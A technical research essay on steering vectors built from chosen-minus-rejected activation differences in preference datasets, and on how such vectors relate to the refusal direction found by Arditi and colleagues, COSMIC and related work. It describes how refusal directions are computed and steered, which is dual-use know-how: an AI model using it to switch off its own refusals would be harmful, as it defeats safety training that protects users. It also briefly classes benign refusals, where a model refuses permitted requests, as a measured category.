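Researchers have used this algebra for steering vectors since at least 2023. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) treats the average activation on sports stories as the sum of a sports part, a story part and a large constant that all activations share. Before any subtraction, the averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL all matched nearly the same vocabulary tokens, such as "enormous" and "massive". After subtracting the average for stories of mixed genres, the sports vector matched "scoreboard", "spectators" and "Wembley". This evidence is anecdotal and comes from an old model, but it matches what the formula predicts.

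The formula assumes that contributions add, so refusing moves the activation equally far whether or not the response has bullet points. It also assumes that each attribute has one fixed direction. If a model represents refusing a dangerous request differently from refusing an impossible one, the average blends the two directions, weighted by how often each kind of refusal occurs.

Some evidence on whether attributes combine additively comes from people's votes, though not from activations. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous models. They tested all ten pairwise interactions between five formatting features, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. By contrast, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that in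 HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, length, refusal, toxicity and relevance to the prompt had weak effects individually, but their interactions influenced what reward models learned. That seems natural for refusal, which is a good answer to some prompts and a bad one to others.

### An invented example

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses in a preference dataset differ mainly in formatting and refusal, and that all the directions are perpendicular. Formatting is 30 percentage points more common in chosen responses and has a strength of 4. Refusal is 7 points more common and has a strength of 6. All other differences add up to a component of length 0.5.

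| Component | All prompts | Only prompts where refusal is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |
| Refusal | 0.07 × 6 = 0.42 | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cosine with refusal | 0.31 | 0.99 |

The cosine in the middle column is

$$\frac{0.42}{\sqrt{1.2^2 + 0.42^2 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.31$$

Both columns use the same model and refusal direction, and differ only in the choice of prompts. Refusal has a larger strength than formatting, yet the full dataset gives a vector that mostly represents formatting. A researcher with the right-hand dataset would instead conclude that preference pairs recover the refusal direction almost perfectly. In Llama 3.1 8B, a cosine of 0.31 would still be about twenty standard deviations above chance.

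Real directions are rarely perpendicular, and their overlap can hide a component completely. Suppose that refusals tend to be plain text, and that the formatting and refusal directions have a cosine of -0.35. The formatting component then contributes 1.2 × (-0.35) = -0.42 along the refusal direction, which cancels the 0.42 from the refusal component. The average difference would have a cosine of zero with the refusal direction even though chosen responses refuse more often.

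Small samples also add noise to the average difference. If each pair's difference also had an independent random component of length 10, averaging 100 pairs, the number La Cava and Tagarelli used to compute their vectors, would leave a random component of length about $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$. That is nearly as long as the formatting component, and the cosine with refusal would fall from 0.31 to about 0.25. With 10,000 pairs, the random component would be only 0.1 long.

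### What the shared prompt removes

Activations on prompt tokens are identical for the chosen and rejected responses, so they cancel and only response tokens contribute to the vector. In *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, Wang and Hegde (2024) used this fact to process each prompt once instead of twice, which made DPO training 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast on popular datasets without changing the result.

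Response tokens still carry information about the prompt because attention brings it forward. If both landlord responses are about offices and deposits, that subject matter is part of $c(x)$ and cancels too. Differences in how the two responses relate to the prompt remain, such as when one complies with the request and the other declines.

It also matters whether researchers average activations over the response alone or over the whole text. Let $\bar p$ be the average activation over the prompt, $\bar r^+$ and $\bar r^-$ the averages over the two responses, and $w^+$ and $w^-$ the fractions of each text that the response takes up. The difference between the whole-text averages is

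$$w^+(\bar r^+ - \bar r^-) + (w^+ - w^-)(\bar r^- - \bar p)$$

If the responses are equally long, the last term vanishes and the vector keeps its direction but shrinks. It shrinks more when the response is a smaller share of the text. Based on Wang and Hegde's figures for typical prompt and response lengths, that share is about 70% in UltraFeedback, 32% in HH-RLHF and 8% in TLDR, a summarisation dataset.

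If the chosen response is longer, the last term is not zero. It points from prompt text towards response text, whatever the responses are about. With a prompt of 100 tokens, a chosen response of 200 and a rejected one of 100, it equals a sixth of the difference between the mean activations of the two types of text. Averaging over the whole text therefore makes the vector depend on response length, even if the responses are otherwise alike. Averaging over only the response tokens avoids this.

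In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) could tell activations on chosen and rejected responses apart when they averaged over the response, but not when they averaged over the whole input. They plotted individual responses rather than paired differences, so variation between prompts probably hid the difference between chosen and rejected responses in the whole-input averages.

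Chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt can still differ in wording. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes this problem for an ordinary concept vector, which contrasts long-term with immediate choices. In one dataset, the long-term options contained explicit time words, so a vector from it would partly encode vocabulary. The researchers instead used 300 pairs from another dataset that only implied the time frame. Developers who collect preference pairs seldom control wording this way.

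### How far apart are real chosen and rejected responses?

Galatolo and Beloucif recorded activations from models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on three standard preference datasets. The activations for chosen and rejected responses mostly overlapped but had different averages, even in models with no preference training. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the averages came together, so the difference was not an artefact of the plots. But this test cannot show what the difference consists of, because a consistent gap in length between chosen and rejected responses would also disappear after shuffling.

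The size of the gap depended more on the dataset than on the model. Linear probes that predicted which responses people had chosen were more than 75% accurate on Nectar but only about 60% accurate on HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree with each other about 63% of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif also report a Cohen's $d$ of 2.6 to 3.8 between chosen and rejected responses and call the separation very substantial. This is hard to reconcile with the probe accuracies, because a classifier could get about 90% right if two groups with bell-shaped distributions were 2.6 standard deviations apart along one line. They computed $d$ over the full activation space, so the usual benchmark of 0.8 for a "large" effect probably doesn't apply.

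*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares individual neurons in small reward models. The typical difference in a neuron's activation between the chosen and rejected responses was 0.0026 in models trained on helpfulness and 0.0082 in models trained on harmlessness. The researchers conclude that mostly the same neurons process both responses. The chosen-minus-rejected vector is therefore small, so minor attributes that differ consistently between the responses can easily influence its direction.

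### Measurable and expressed preferences

Finding out which attributes have a large $D_k$ requires examining the data. The most thorough attempt is *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which studied seven preference datasets without deciding in advance which attributes to look for.

They distinguish between measurable preferences, which are the ways the two responses in a pair differ, and expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict the label. A dataset in which both responses always refuse, or neither does, cannot measure a preference about refusal. Both kinds enter $D_k$. Let $m_k$ be the fraction of pairs in which exactly one response has attribute $k$, and $q_k$ the fraction of those pairs in which annotators chose that response. Then

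$$D_k = m_k q_k - m_k(1-q_k) = m_k(2q_k - 1)$$

$m_k$ depends on how developers generated the responses, and $2q_k - 1$ depends on the annotators. If either is zero, the attribute drops out of the average. This happens even when annotators care a great deal about the attribute, if half of them want more of it and half want less.

Movva and colleagues converted each response into a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its meaning. They subtracted one response's embedding from the other's in each pair and trained sparse autoencoders on these differences. The embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, so the features describe the text of the responses, not the activations of a model being trained. Each autoencoder had only 32 features, about four of which were active on a typical pair. A feature's value could be positive or negative, depending on which response had more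 of the attribute.

A language model described each feature after seeing five pairs on which the feature was strongly active. Another model judged 300 other pairs using only that description, and the researchers kept the feature if the judgements correlated with its activity. About 20 of the 32 features passed on average, compared with about 5 of 32 when the researchers used the leading principal components of the embedding differences instead. The directions along which preference pairs vary most are therefore usually not concepts that a person could name, so methods that take the first principal component may not find such a concept.

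Finally, they used the features to predict the labels. On five datasets, the features had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The features achieved an average of 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, ranging from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on LMArena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models.

On HH-RLHF, a short list of named attributes leaves out most of what a reward model can learn. This may be partly because the features come from the responses alone. When Movva and colleagues added terms combining prompt and response to a simpler predictor, its AUROC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. The plain average difference has a similar limitation because it merges refusals of dangerous requests with refusals of harmless ones.

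Several checks suggest that the features are real. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive ones. Three outside researchers found all 47 features they reviewed interpretable. However, the analysis is correlational and excludes questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding.

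### Datasets disagree about refusal

How developers generate responses determines what a dataset can measure. PRISM's paired responses come from 21 language models and differ in style, tone and whether they refuse. For Community Alignment, the developers prompted a single model to write four answers with diverse values, so the responses differ mainly in topic and emphasis. None of the 31 features that Movva and colleagues list for this dataset is about refusing. A chosen-minus-rejected vector from Community Alignment should therefore have almost no refusal component, whatever its annotators think of refusals. This may partly explain why Eldagla and colleagues, who used both datasets, found that their preference direction was no closer to safety than expected by chance.

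The annotators for LMArena and HH-RLHF also disagree about refusals. The strongest effect on LMArena was against refusing. Responses that refused won about a third of the time, and their win rate was 31 percentage points lower than that of responses whose rival refused. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points.

Multiplying a feature's effect on the win rate by the share of pairs in which it occurs gives a rough estimate of $D_k$. The last column of this table gives this estimate for refusal, with the sign reversed where the feature describes not refusing.

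| Dataset | Feature | Effect on win rate | Share of pairs | Estimated $D$ for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | -31 points | 16% | -0.05 |
| PRISM | informative answer, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 points | 23% | -0.10 |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | -14 points | 9% | +0.01 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | -34 points | 27% | +0.09 |

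These are estimates from published figures, not measurements of $D_k$. Movva and colleagues controlled for length, which a plain average does not do, and the PRISM feature combines refusals with other short replies. But the estimates differ in sign between datasets, so the refusal component of a chosen-minus-rejected vector probably does too. A vector from PKU-SafeRLHF should point partly towards refusal, and one from LMArena partly away from it. In an equal mixture of the two datasets, the estimates would nearly cancel, leaving about +0.02.

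The sign for HH-RLHF is the least certain. Its annotators also disliked responses that deflected or expressed uncertainty, which lost 14 points and occurred in 23% of pairs. That gives a $D$ of about -0.03, larger in magnitude than the +0.01 for refusing harmful requests. If a model represents deflection and refusal along similar directions, the overall component could be negative even in a dataset designed partly to teach harmlessness. Since hedging can also signal honesty, the same preference could push the vector away from honesty.

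A separate study, *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025), supports the estimate for LMArena. It used a language model to judge which response in each of 10,000 LMArena pairs showed more of a given trait, then compared those judgments with the human votes. Its "strength" score is the share of pairs in which the trait differs, multiplied by the agreement beyond chance. When chance agreement is one half, this equals $m_k(2q_k-1)$, the formula for $D_k$. Refusal scored -0.05, the same as the estimate above. Structured formatting scored +0.17, verbosity +0.16 and factual correctness +0.11.

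We can replace the invented values of $D$ in the earlier example with these scores and keep its invented strengths. Formatting becomes 0.17 × 4 = 0.68 and refusal becomes -0.05 × 6 = -0.30. With everything else still at 0.5, the cosine with refusal is about -0.33. The strengths are still invented because these studies of text cannot measure how far each attribute moves a model's activations.

Bhalla and colleagues come closer by counting SAE features inside a model. For each pair, they score a feature +1 if it is active often enough on the chosen response but not on the rejected one, and -1 in the opposite case. They average these scores over groups of related features. This is a version of $D_k$ that uses the model's SAE features, although it ignores how strongly each feature is active. Such differences may not predict what training changes.

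Movva and colleagues did test whether the preference against refusals affects a reward model. In the LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, they found that the rejected response had usually refused a toxic request correctly, while the chosen one often contained unsafe material. They swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, a small part of the dataset, and trained a reward model on the result. With the original labels, the reward model favoured unsafe answers, scoring 8.9% on a safety benchmark where guessing would give 25%. Swapping the labels raised its accuracy to 46.2% and barely changed its other scores.

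LMArena users disfavoured responses that avoided sexual content, by 14 points, and the preference persisted after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. An LMArena vector could therefore point towards harmful content for reasons other than users' dislike of refusals.

A component of the vector does not show why annotators chose as they did. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. With a prevalence of 13%, that gives a $D$ of about -0.04, nearly as large as the one for refusal on LMArena. The examples suggest that annotators disliked responses that lectured, though someone who saw only the vector might infer that they opposed environmentalism. Users had asked about things like outfits for a formal event, and the losing response lectured them about renting clothes. Opposition to environmentalism also seems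 less likely because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

### Length and formatting

Length and formatting differ between chosen and rejected responses in many datasets, and unlike refusal, they matter on nearly every type of prompt. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that in an LMArena dataset of about 50,000 conversations, preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. Human voters and GPT-4 both favoured longer responses, bold text and lists. These biases were weaker in UltraFeedback.

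*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response contained a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, so $2q_k - 1$ is 0.31. For jargon, the corresponding figures were only 54.4% and 0.09.

The size of these components also depends on who labels the pairs. Findeis and colleagues analysed MultiPref, in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same responses. Verbosity scored 0.30 to 0.32 with experts, 0.37 with non-experts and 0.38 with GPT-4 Turbo. Structured formatting followed the same order. So two vectors computed from the same texts can differ because of the labels alone, and AI labels should produce the vector with larger length and formatting components.

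Separating these attributes is difficult because they occur together. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how much each formatting feature raised the odds of winning a vote. One standard deviation more bold text raised the odds by 27% with no controls, by 19% after controlling for the other formatting features, and by about 11% after also controlling for length and language. Controlling for the other formatting features reduced the estimated effects of headers and lists by about 60%.

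A difference of means does not adjust for correlations between features. If people vote for bold text, and bold responses also tend to have lists, $D_k$ for lists is positive even if nobody cares about lists. The vector then contains the full difference in both. A linear probe trained on the same activations accounts for these correlations, as a joint regression does, so it may give lists little weight.

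A researcher could restrict the comparison to prompts that might warrant refusal, as in the invented example, or to pairs of similar length and format. Another option is to build pairs that isolate the unwanted attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite a response to make it more verbose, for example, and then rewrite the result back to normal. Because the model wrote both versions, the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel. Subtracting activations on such pairs would give a direction for verbosity, which a researcher could remove from the chosen-minus-rejected vector.

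That could also remove something annotators had good reason to value, because a longer answer is sometimes more complete. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the Compar:IA rankings for presentation, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted rankings measured capability better.

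## Can chosen-minus-rejected differences be used to steer a model?

Chosen-minus-rejected differences can steer models, at least small ones. Researchers have used them to raise scores in mathematics, coding and chat without changing any weights. It is harder to tell which part of the difference raises the scores, and whether that part matches a concept such as refusal or honesty.

### Steering with 100 preference pairs

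La Cava and Tagarelli ran the simplest experiment, with the vectors from 100 mathematics or coding pairs mentioned earlier. Their method, PaLRS, needs no training. They built a vector for each skill in five steps:

1. They dropped the question and ran each response through the model on its own. They recorded activations at the template tokens that normally come between a user's message and the model's reply.
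2. For each of these token positions $i$, and each layer $\ell$ between 30% and 90% of the way through the model, they computed a chosen-minus-rejected vector. This gave many candidates $r_{i,\ell}$.
3. They selected the candidate with the largest positive dot product with $\mu_\ell^+$, the average activation on chosen responses at that layer.
4. They rescaled this vector to the same length as $\mu_\ell^+$.
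5. While the model wrote its answers, they added the rescaled vector to its activations at that layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. The best strengths were between 0.2 and 0.8.

Without the question, the model's input often lacked the information needed to determine whether a solution was correct. The vector may therefore capture the style of good solutions more than their correctness.

The table shows the share of problems each of five models solved before and after steering with the vector for the skill being tested. The problems come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

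| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Llama 8B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

All ten scores rose, by an average of 7 percentage points on each benchmark. Scores on five tests of general knowledge and reasoning mostly changed by less than 3%.

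### How much of the gain is real?

The true gains are probably smaller than reported. La Cava and Tagarelli used tinyBenchmarks, a collection of reduced benchmarks that typically have 100 questions each, so OLMo's gain in mathematics amounts to two or three questions. They treat gains above 2% as significant because that is the reduced benchmarks' average error. But they report only the best settings for each model, including the random seed that determined which 100 pairs they used, and the best of many noisy scores will usually beat the baseline even if steering has no effect.

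GSM8K scoring also checks only the final answer. In one reported example of improvement, a dentist drills 4 of a patient's 30 teeth and caps 11, and the question is what percentage he fixes. The steered model subtracted both numbers from 30 and counted the remaining 15 teeth as the fixed ones. It still got the right answer, 50%, because 4 + 11 is also 15.

The closest thing to a control is the vector for the other skill, since there are no results for a random vector or one from shuffled labels. The coding vector improved coding more than the mathematics vector did in all five models, and the mathematics vector was better for mathematics in four. The choice of pairs therefore seems to matter, although the settings were also the best ones for each skill. In the fifth model, OLMo, the coding vector raised the mathematics score to 0.78, slightly more than the mathematics vector did. That would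 make sense if both vectors encouraged something general, such as working in careful steps.

Another concern is that the selection rule in step 3 favours vectors that point along the large common component that all activations share. Suppose the first coordinate is this common component and the average chosen activation is (10, 1) at two token positions. If the average rejected activation is (9, 0) at the first position and (10, -2) at the second, the candidate vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 3). Their dot products with (10, 1) are 11 and 3, so the rule picks the first vector, even though the second is longer and contains none of the common component.

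The size of the added vector makes this more plausible. With $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8, the vector was 20% to 80% as long as the average activation on chosen responses. If it lay mostly along the common component, it would mainly lengthen the activations, and the normalisation step in later layers would cancel much of the effect. That would explain how the models tolerated such a large vector. Measuring the angle between the selected vector and the average activation would settle the question.

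La Cava and Tagarelli also compared PaLRS with DPO and SimPO, a similar training method that needs no reference model. They trained models with DPO and SimPO on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs and kept the best scores. On GSM8K, PaLRS beat both methods in four models and tied with SimPO in Llama 1B. It was also much faster, taking about 25 seconds for Llama 8B compared with 2,444 for DPO. But the comparison may have favoured PaLRS, because La Cava and Tagarelli searched over seeds, layers, positions and strengths for it but list only one configuration for DPO. That configuration has a very low learning rate, a batch size of 8 and three passes over the data, so training on 100 pairs gives fewer than 40 updates.

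### Teaching the model the preference first

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced an earlier method, RAHF, in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*. It uses the same kind of data but computes a different vector. RAHF first trains a model on human preferences, in one of two ways. One version trains a single model to write like the chosen responses after one instruction and like the rejected responses after the opposite instruction. The other trains one copy of the model on chosen responses and another on rejected ones.

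They then ran the same response $y$ under both conditions and subtracted the activations. For the single model, with instructions $p^+$ and $p^-$, the difference is

$$v = h(p^+, x, y) - h(p^-, x, y)$$

Finally, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to move the original model's activations by a multiple of $v$.

The response is identical on both sides, so its length and wording cancel. This leaves the change in the model's activations when it treats the response as preferred, which can vary by token. In the version with two copies, $v$ is the difference between two models' activations on the same text, so it is closer to a training shift than to a chosen-minus-rejected vector.

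Liu and colleagues tested RAHF on Llama 2 7B with pairs from UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, GPT-4 preferred answers from RAHF's single-model version to those of an older OpenAI model 87% of the time, compared with 84% for DPO. Human judges preferred RAHF to DPO in 41% of comparisons and DPO to RAHF in 21%. RAHF performed worse when the researchers skipped the preference-learning step. But neither method they used in that test subtracted rejected responses from chosen ones, so the test doesn't show how well a plain chosen-minus-rejected vector would have worked.

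A steering vector can also be learned directly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) trains one with bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO), on pairs in which one response seeks a relationship with the user and the other avoids one. A loss similar to DPO's adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the first response more likely and subtracting it makes the second more likely. The loss depends only on the vector's effect on the output, so the learned vector need not resemble the average difference in activations between the two kinds of response.

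### Making the vector depend on the prompt

A single vector pushes every response in the same direction, whatever the user asked. This is a problem when the right behaviour depends on the request. Suppose that 10% of the prompts in a dataset are dangerous, and that on these prompts refusals are 80 percentage points more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. On the other 90%, refusals are 9 points less common among chosen responses. The overall difference is

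$$0.1 \times 0.80 - 0.9 \times 0.09 \approx 0$$

The average therefore has almost no refusal component, although annotators had a clear preference on both kinds of prompt. Computing a separate difference for each kind of prompt would preserve both preferences.

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, do something similar with two sparse autoencoders. One describes the prompt using features from an early layer, and the other describes the response using features from a later layer. Let $g_i(x)$ be 1 if prompt feature $i$ is active on a large enough share of the prompt's tokens, and 0 otherwise. Let $\rho_j(x,y)$ be the share of response tokens on which response feature $j$ is active. From $N$ preference pairs, they compute a table with the entries

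$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\left[\rho_j(x_k,y_k^+) - \rho_j(x_k,y_k^-)\right]$$

Each row uses only the pairs whose prompts have feature $i$. If $g_i$ were always 1, every row would contain the same global chosen-minus-rejected difference, expressed in SAE features.

For a new prompt, they add up the rows for its 32 most active features. They then find the 16 response features with the lowest totals, the ones most typical of rejected responses to similar prompts. As the model writes, they weaken each of these features on any token where it is active.

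The DSPA paper compares its method with two kinds of steering that ignore the prompt, a fixed dense direction and a fixed set of SAE features. All the methods used the same UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives GPT-4o's scores, out of 10, for answers to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.12 |
| Fixed direction | 4.32 | 4.36 | 4.48 |
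| Fixed SAE features | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.24 |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 5.02 | 4.86 |
| DPO | 4.36 | 5.05 | 5.52 |

The fixed direction is the closest of these to a plain chosen-minus-rejected vector, though it may not be a simple difference of means. It raised the MT-Bench scores of two models but lowered the AlpacaEval scores of all three. DSPA beat the fixed direction on both benchmarks in every model, although Gemma 2 9B scored slightly worse on AlpacaEval with DSPA than with no steering.

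Extra data helped DSPA more consistently than it helped the fixed direction. When Wedgwood and colleagues used 250 pairs instead of about 61,000, DSPA's MT-Bench scores were lower in all three models. The fixed direction scored lower in Gemma 2 2B but slightly higher in the other two. This fits the example above, because more pairs make an average more precise but can't restore preferences that cancel out.

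Prompt dependence may not explain the whole advantage. DSPA also changes a feature only on tokens where it is active, whereas a dense vector changes activations whether or not the unwanted behaviour is present. Some of the gain could also reflect a bias toward certain styles, since the judges were language models. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because DSPA's AlpacaEval answers in the Gemma models were slightly shorter than those of the unsteered models.

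### A preference vector from the model's own choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, use "preference vector" in a different sense, for the direction of a linear probe that predicts how strongly a model favours a task. They offered models pairs of tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a request for a story, and recorded which task each model carried out. From these choices they estimated how strongly the model favoured each of 6,000 tasks, then fitted the probe to predict these scores from the activation at the end of the task prompt. The vector does not come from annotators' labels or from chosen and rejected responses.

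In Gemma 3 27B, adding the vector to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's changed how often the model picked the first task, from about 1% of the time at the most negative strength to 99% at the most positive. At these extremes, the added vector was only 6% as long as a typical activation. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. In the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, the probe predicted the model's choices even better, but steering with it barely worked in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks.

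The vector seems to represent what the model's current character favours, rather than harmlessness itself. By default, Gemma's activations scored lower along the vector for harmful tasks than for harmless ones. When the prompt told Gemma to play a cruel character, the order reversed. A chosen-minus-rejected vector, by contrast, summarises what annotators favoured. Preference training might make the two more similar, but a model's choices between tasks can't replace the labels on its training data.

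### Does steering reveal a named concept?

Together, the PaLRS and DSPA results suggest that preference labels leave a linear trace in a model's activations that can be used for steering. They don't show that the trace is a concept such as refusal or honesty, since quite different vectors can have similar effects on behaviour. Gilg and colleagues computed a vector from choices between tasks and found that steering with it also changed how readily Gemma refused requests. A change in refusals is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents refusal.

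Successful steering also doesn't show that a model relies on the direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed their direction from Gemma's activations, the model still made the same choice on 98% to 99% of pairs. Other directions apparently carried enough information for it to choose as before.

DSPA gives some idea of what the trace contains, because its SAE features have labels. Wedgwood and colleagues examined the 50 features most typical of rejected responses in Gemma 2 9B and the 50 most typical of chosen responses. In the rejected group, 34 features concerned the flow of conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, compared with 28 in the chosen group and 15 of 50 random features. Only one feature across both groups was directly about safety. It represented questions or statements about illegal or harmful activities, and was the second most typical of rejected responses.

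A language model wrote these labels, and the researchers did not check them systematically. The safety label is especially uncertain because the same feature had a label about hedging and confusion before Wedgwood and colleagues fine-tuned the SAE on preference data. Their ranking also adds up each feature's differences across all kinds of prompt, so it could miss a refusal feature that is more common in chosen responses to dangerous requests but less common in chosen responses to harmless ones.

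## Do preference pairs recover the refusal direction?

Preference pairs probably recover the refusal direction only in part. There is no direct comparison, but the closest available ones give cosines between about 0.1 and 0.7, depending on what the researchers held fixed and where they read the activations. Researchers compute the standard refusal direction by comparing different requests, whereas a preference pair compares two responses to the same request.

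### The standard refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took 128 harmful instructions from collections of dangerous requests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They ran each instruction through a chat model and read the activations at the template tokens between the instruction and the start of the reply. For each such token $i$ and each layer $\ell$, they computed

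$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \underset{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}}{\text{mean}}\; h_i^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \underset{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}}{\text{mean}}\; h_i^{(\ell)}(x)$$

A model with 32 layers and five template tokens gives 160 candidate directions, one for each layer and token. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" picked one per model, using held-out instructions to find the candidate that affected refusal most while changing little else. In all 13 open chat models tested, intervening on this direction affected whether the model refused.

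To pick the candidate, they checked whether the model's reply was likely to start with a typical refusal token such as "I". That can go wrong, because "I can do that!" starts the same way. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, replaced this check with one that ignores the model's output. Let $\bar a$ be the average activation on harmless requests and $\bar b$ the average on harmful ones, both read in the layers where the two differ most. COSMIC picks the candidate that maximises

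$$\cos(\bar a_{+}, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a, \bar b_{-})$$

where $\bar a_{+}$ is the harmless average after adding the candidate and $\bar b_{-}$ is the harmful average after the opposite change. A good candidate therefore makes each kind of request look like the other inside the model. Across eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the resulting directions steered refusal about as well as those from the earlier method.

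So the refusal direction does not depend on a list of stock refusal phrases. But COSMIC changes only how researchers choose among candidate directions, which are still differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests. A candidate also scores higher if it makes harmless requests look harmful to the model, which may not be the same as making the model refuse.

The refusal direction is fairly stable when the prompts used to compute it change. *RAS* (2026) computes it from five different sets of prompts in a Llama model, and the average cosine between the resulting directions is 0.94. A chosen-minus-rejected vector is unlikely to match the standard direction more closely than that.

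### Changing the request or changing the response

Unlike the harmless requests in the standard contrast, the harmful ones ask for something dangerous and the model is about to refuse them. The difference of means therefore contains both a part for a harmful request, $q$, and a part for refusing, $r$, so the standard direction is roughly $r + q$.

In the earlier landlord example, both responses follow the same request, so $q$ cancels when we subtract the rejected activations from the chosen ones. The chosen response refuses, which contributes $r$. The rejected response explains how to force a lock, which contributes $-w$, where $w$ is the part for harmful text in the response. The difference is roughly $r - w$.

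Suppose the model represents harmful requests and harmful responses along the same direction, so that $q = w$, and that this direction is perpendicular to $r$. Then

$$\cos(r+q,\; r-q) = \frac{\|r\|^2 - \|q\|^2}{\|r\|^2 + \|q\|^2}$$

If $r$ is twice as long as $q$, the cosine is 0.6. If they are equally long, the cosine is zero, even though every chosen response in the dataset refuses and every rejected one complies. Because models might represent the two kinds of harm alike, a low cosine would not show that refusal is missing from the preference data.

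### Separating refusals from harmful requests

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which computed the 11 refusal directions mentioned earlier, also has the closest published stand-in for a safety preference pair. The study sorts requests into four groups, according to whether the model should refuse them and whether it does:

- harmful refused (HR): the model should refuse and does
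- harmful complied (HC): the model should refuse but complies
- benign refused (BR): the model should comply but refuses
- benign complied (BC): the model should comply and does

The standard contrast is essentially HR minus BC, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. It splits exactly into two steps:

$$\mu_{HR} - \mu_{BC} = (\mu_{HR} - \mu_{HC}) + (\mu_{HC} - \mu_{BC})$$

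Here $\mu$ is the average activation for a group. The first step compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful ones that it answers. The second compares harmful requests with benign ones, and the model answers both.

These contrasts use activations from Gemma 2 9B at the token just before the reply. The table shows average cosines between directions computed from small samples and reference directions. Some reference directions come from a large pool of requests, and others come from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with benign ones that sound unsafe.

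| Reference direction | HR − BC | HR − HC | BR − BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR − BC, large pool | 0.92 | not reported | 0.10 |
| HR − HC, large pool | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| HR − BC, XSTest | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| HR − HC, XSTest | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

With the XSTest version of the standard direction as the reference, HR minus HC scores 0.68, almost as high as HR minus BC at 0.70. That would suggest that most of the standard direction is about refusing, but the cosine between the two contrasts is only 0.47 to 0.51 when HR minus HC is the reference. HR minus HC may score high against the XSTest version because the benign requests in XSTest sound dangerous. Contrasting them with harmful requests would remove some of the apparent harm from the standard direction and leave it closer to HR minus HC.

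The benign refusals are harder to reconcile with a single refusal direction. BR minus BC and HR minus HC each compare refused with answered requests of the same kind, so they would match if refusing always moved activations in the same way. Their cosines are only 0.24 to 0.28. The overall averages of BR minus BC and the standard contrast have a cosine of about 0.12.

Sampling noise cannot explain a value that low. Repeated estimates of BR minus BC had an average cosine of 0.77 with each other, and repeated estimates of the standard contrast averaged 0.92. If the two contrasts were noisy estimates of the same direction, the cosine between them should be about $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.92} \approx 0.84$.

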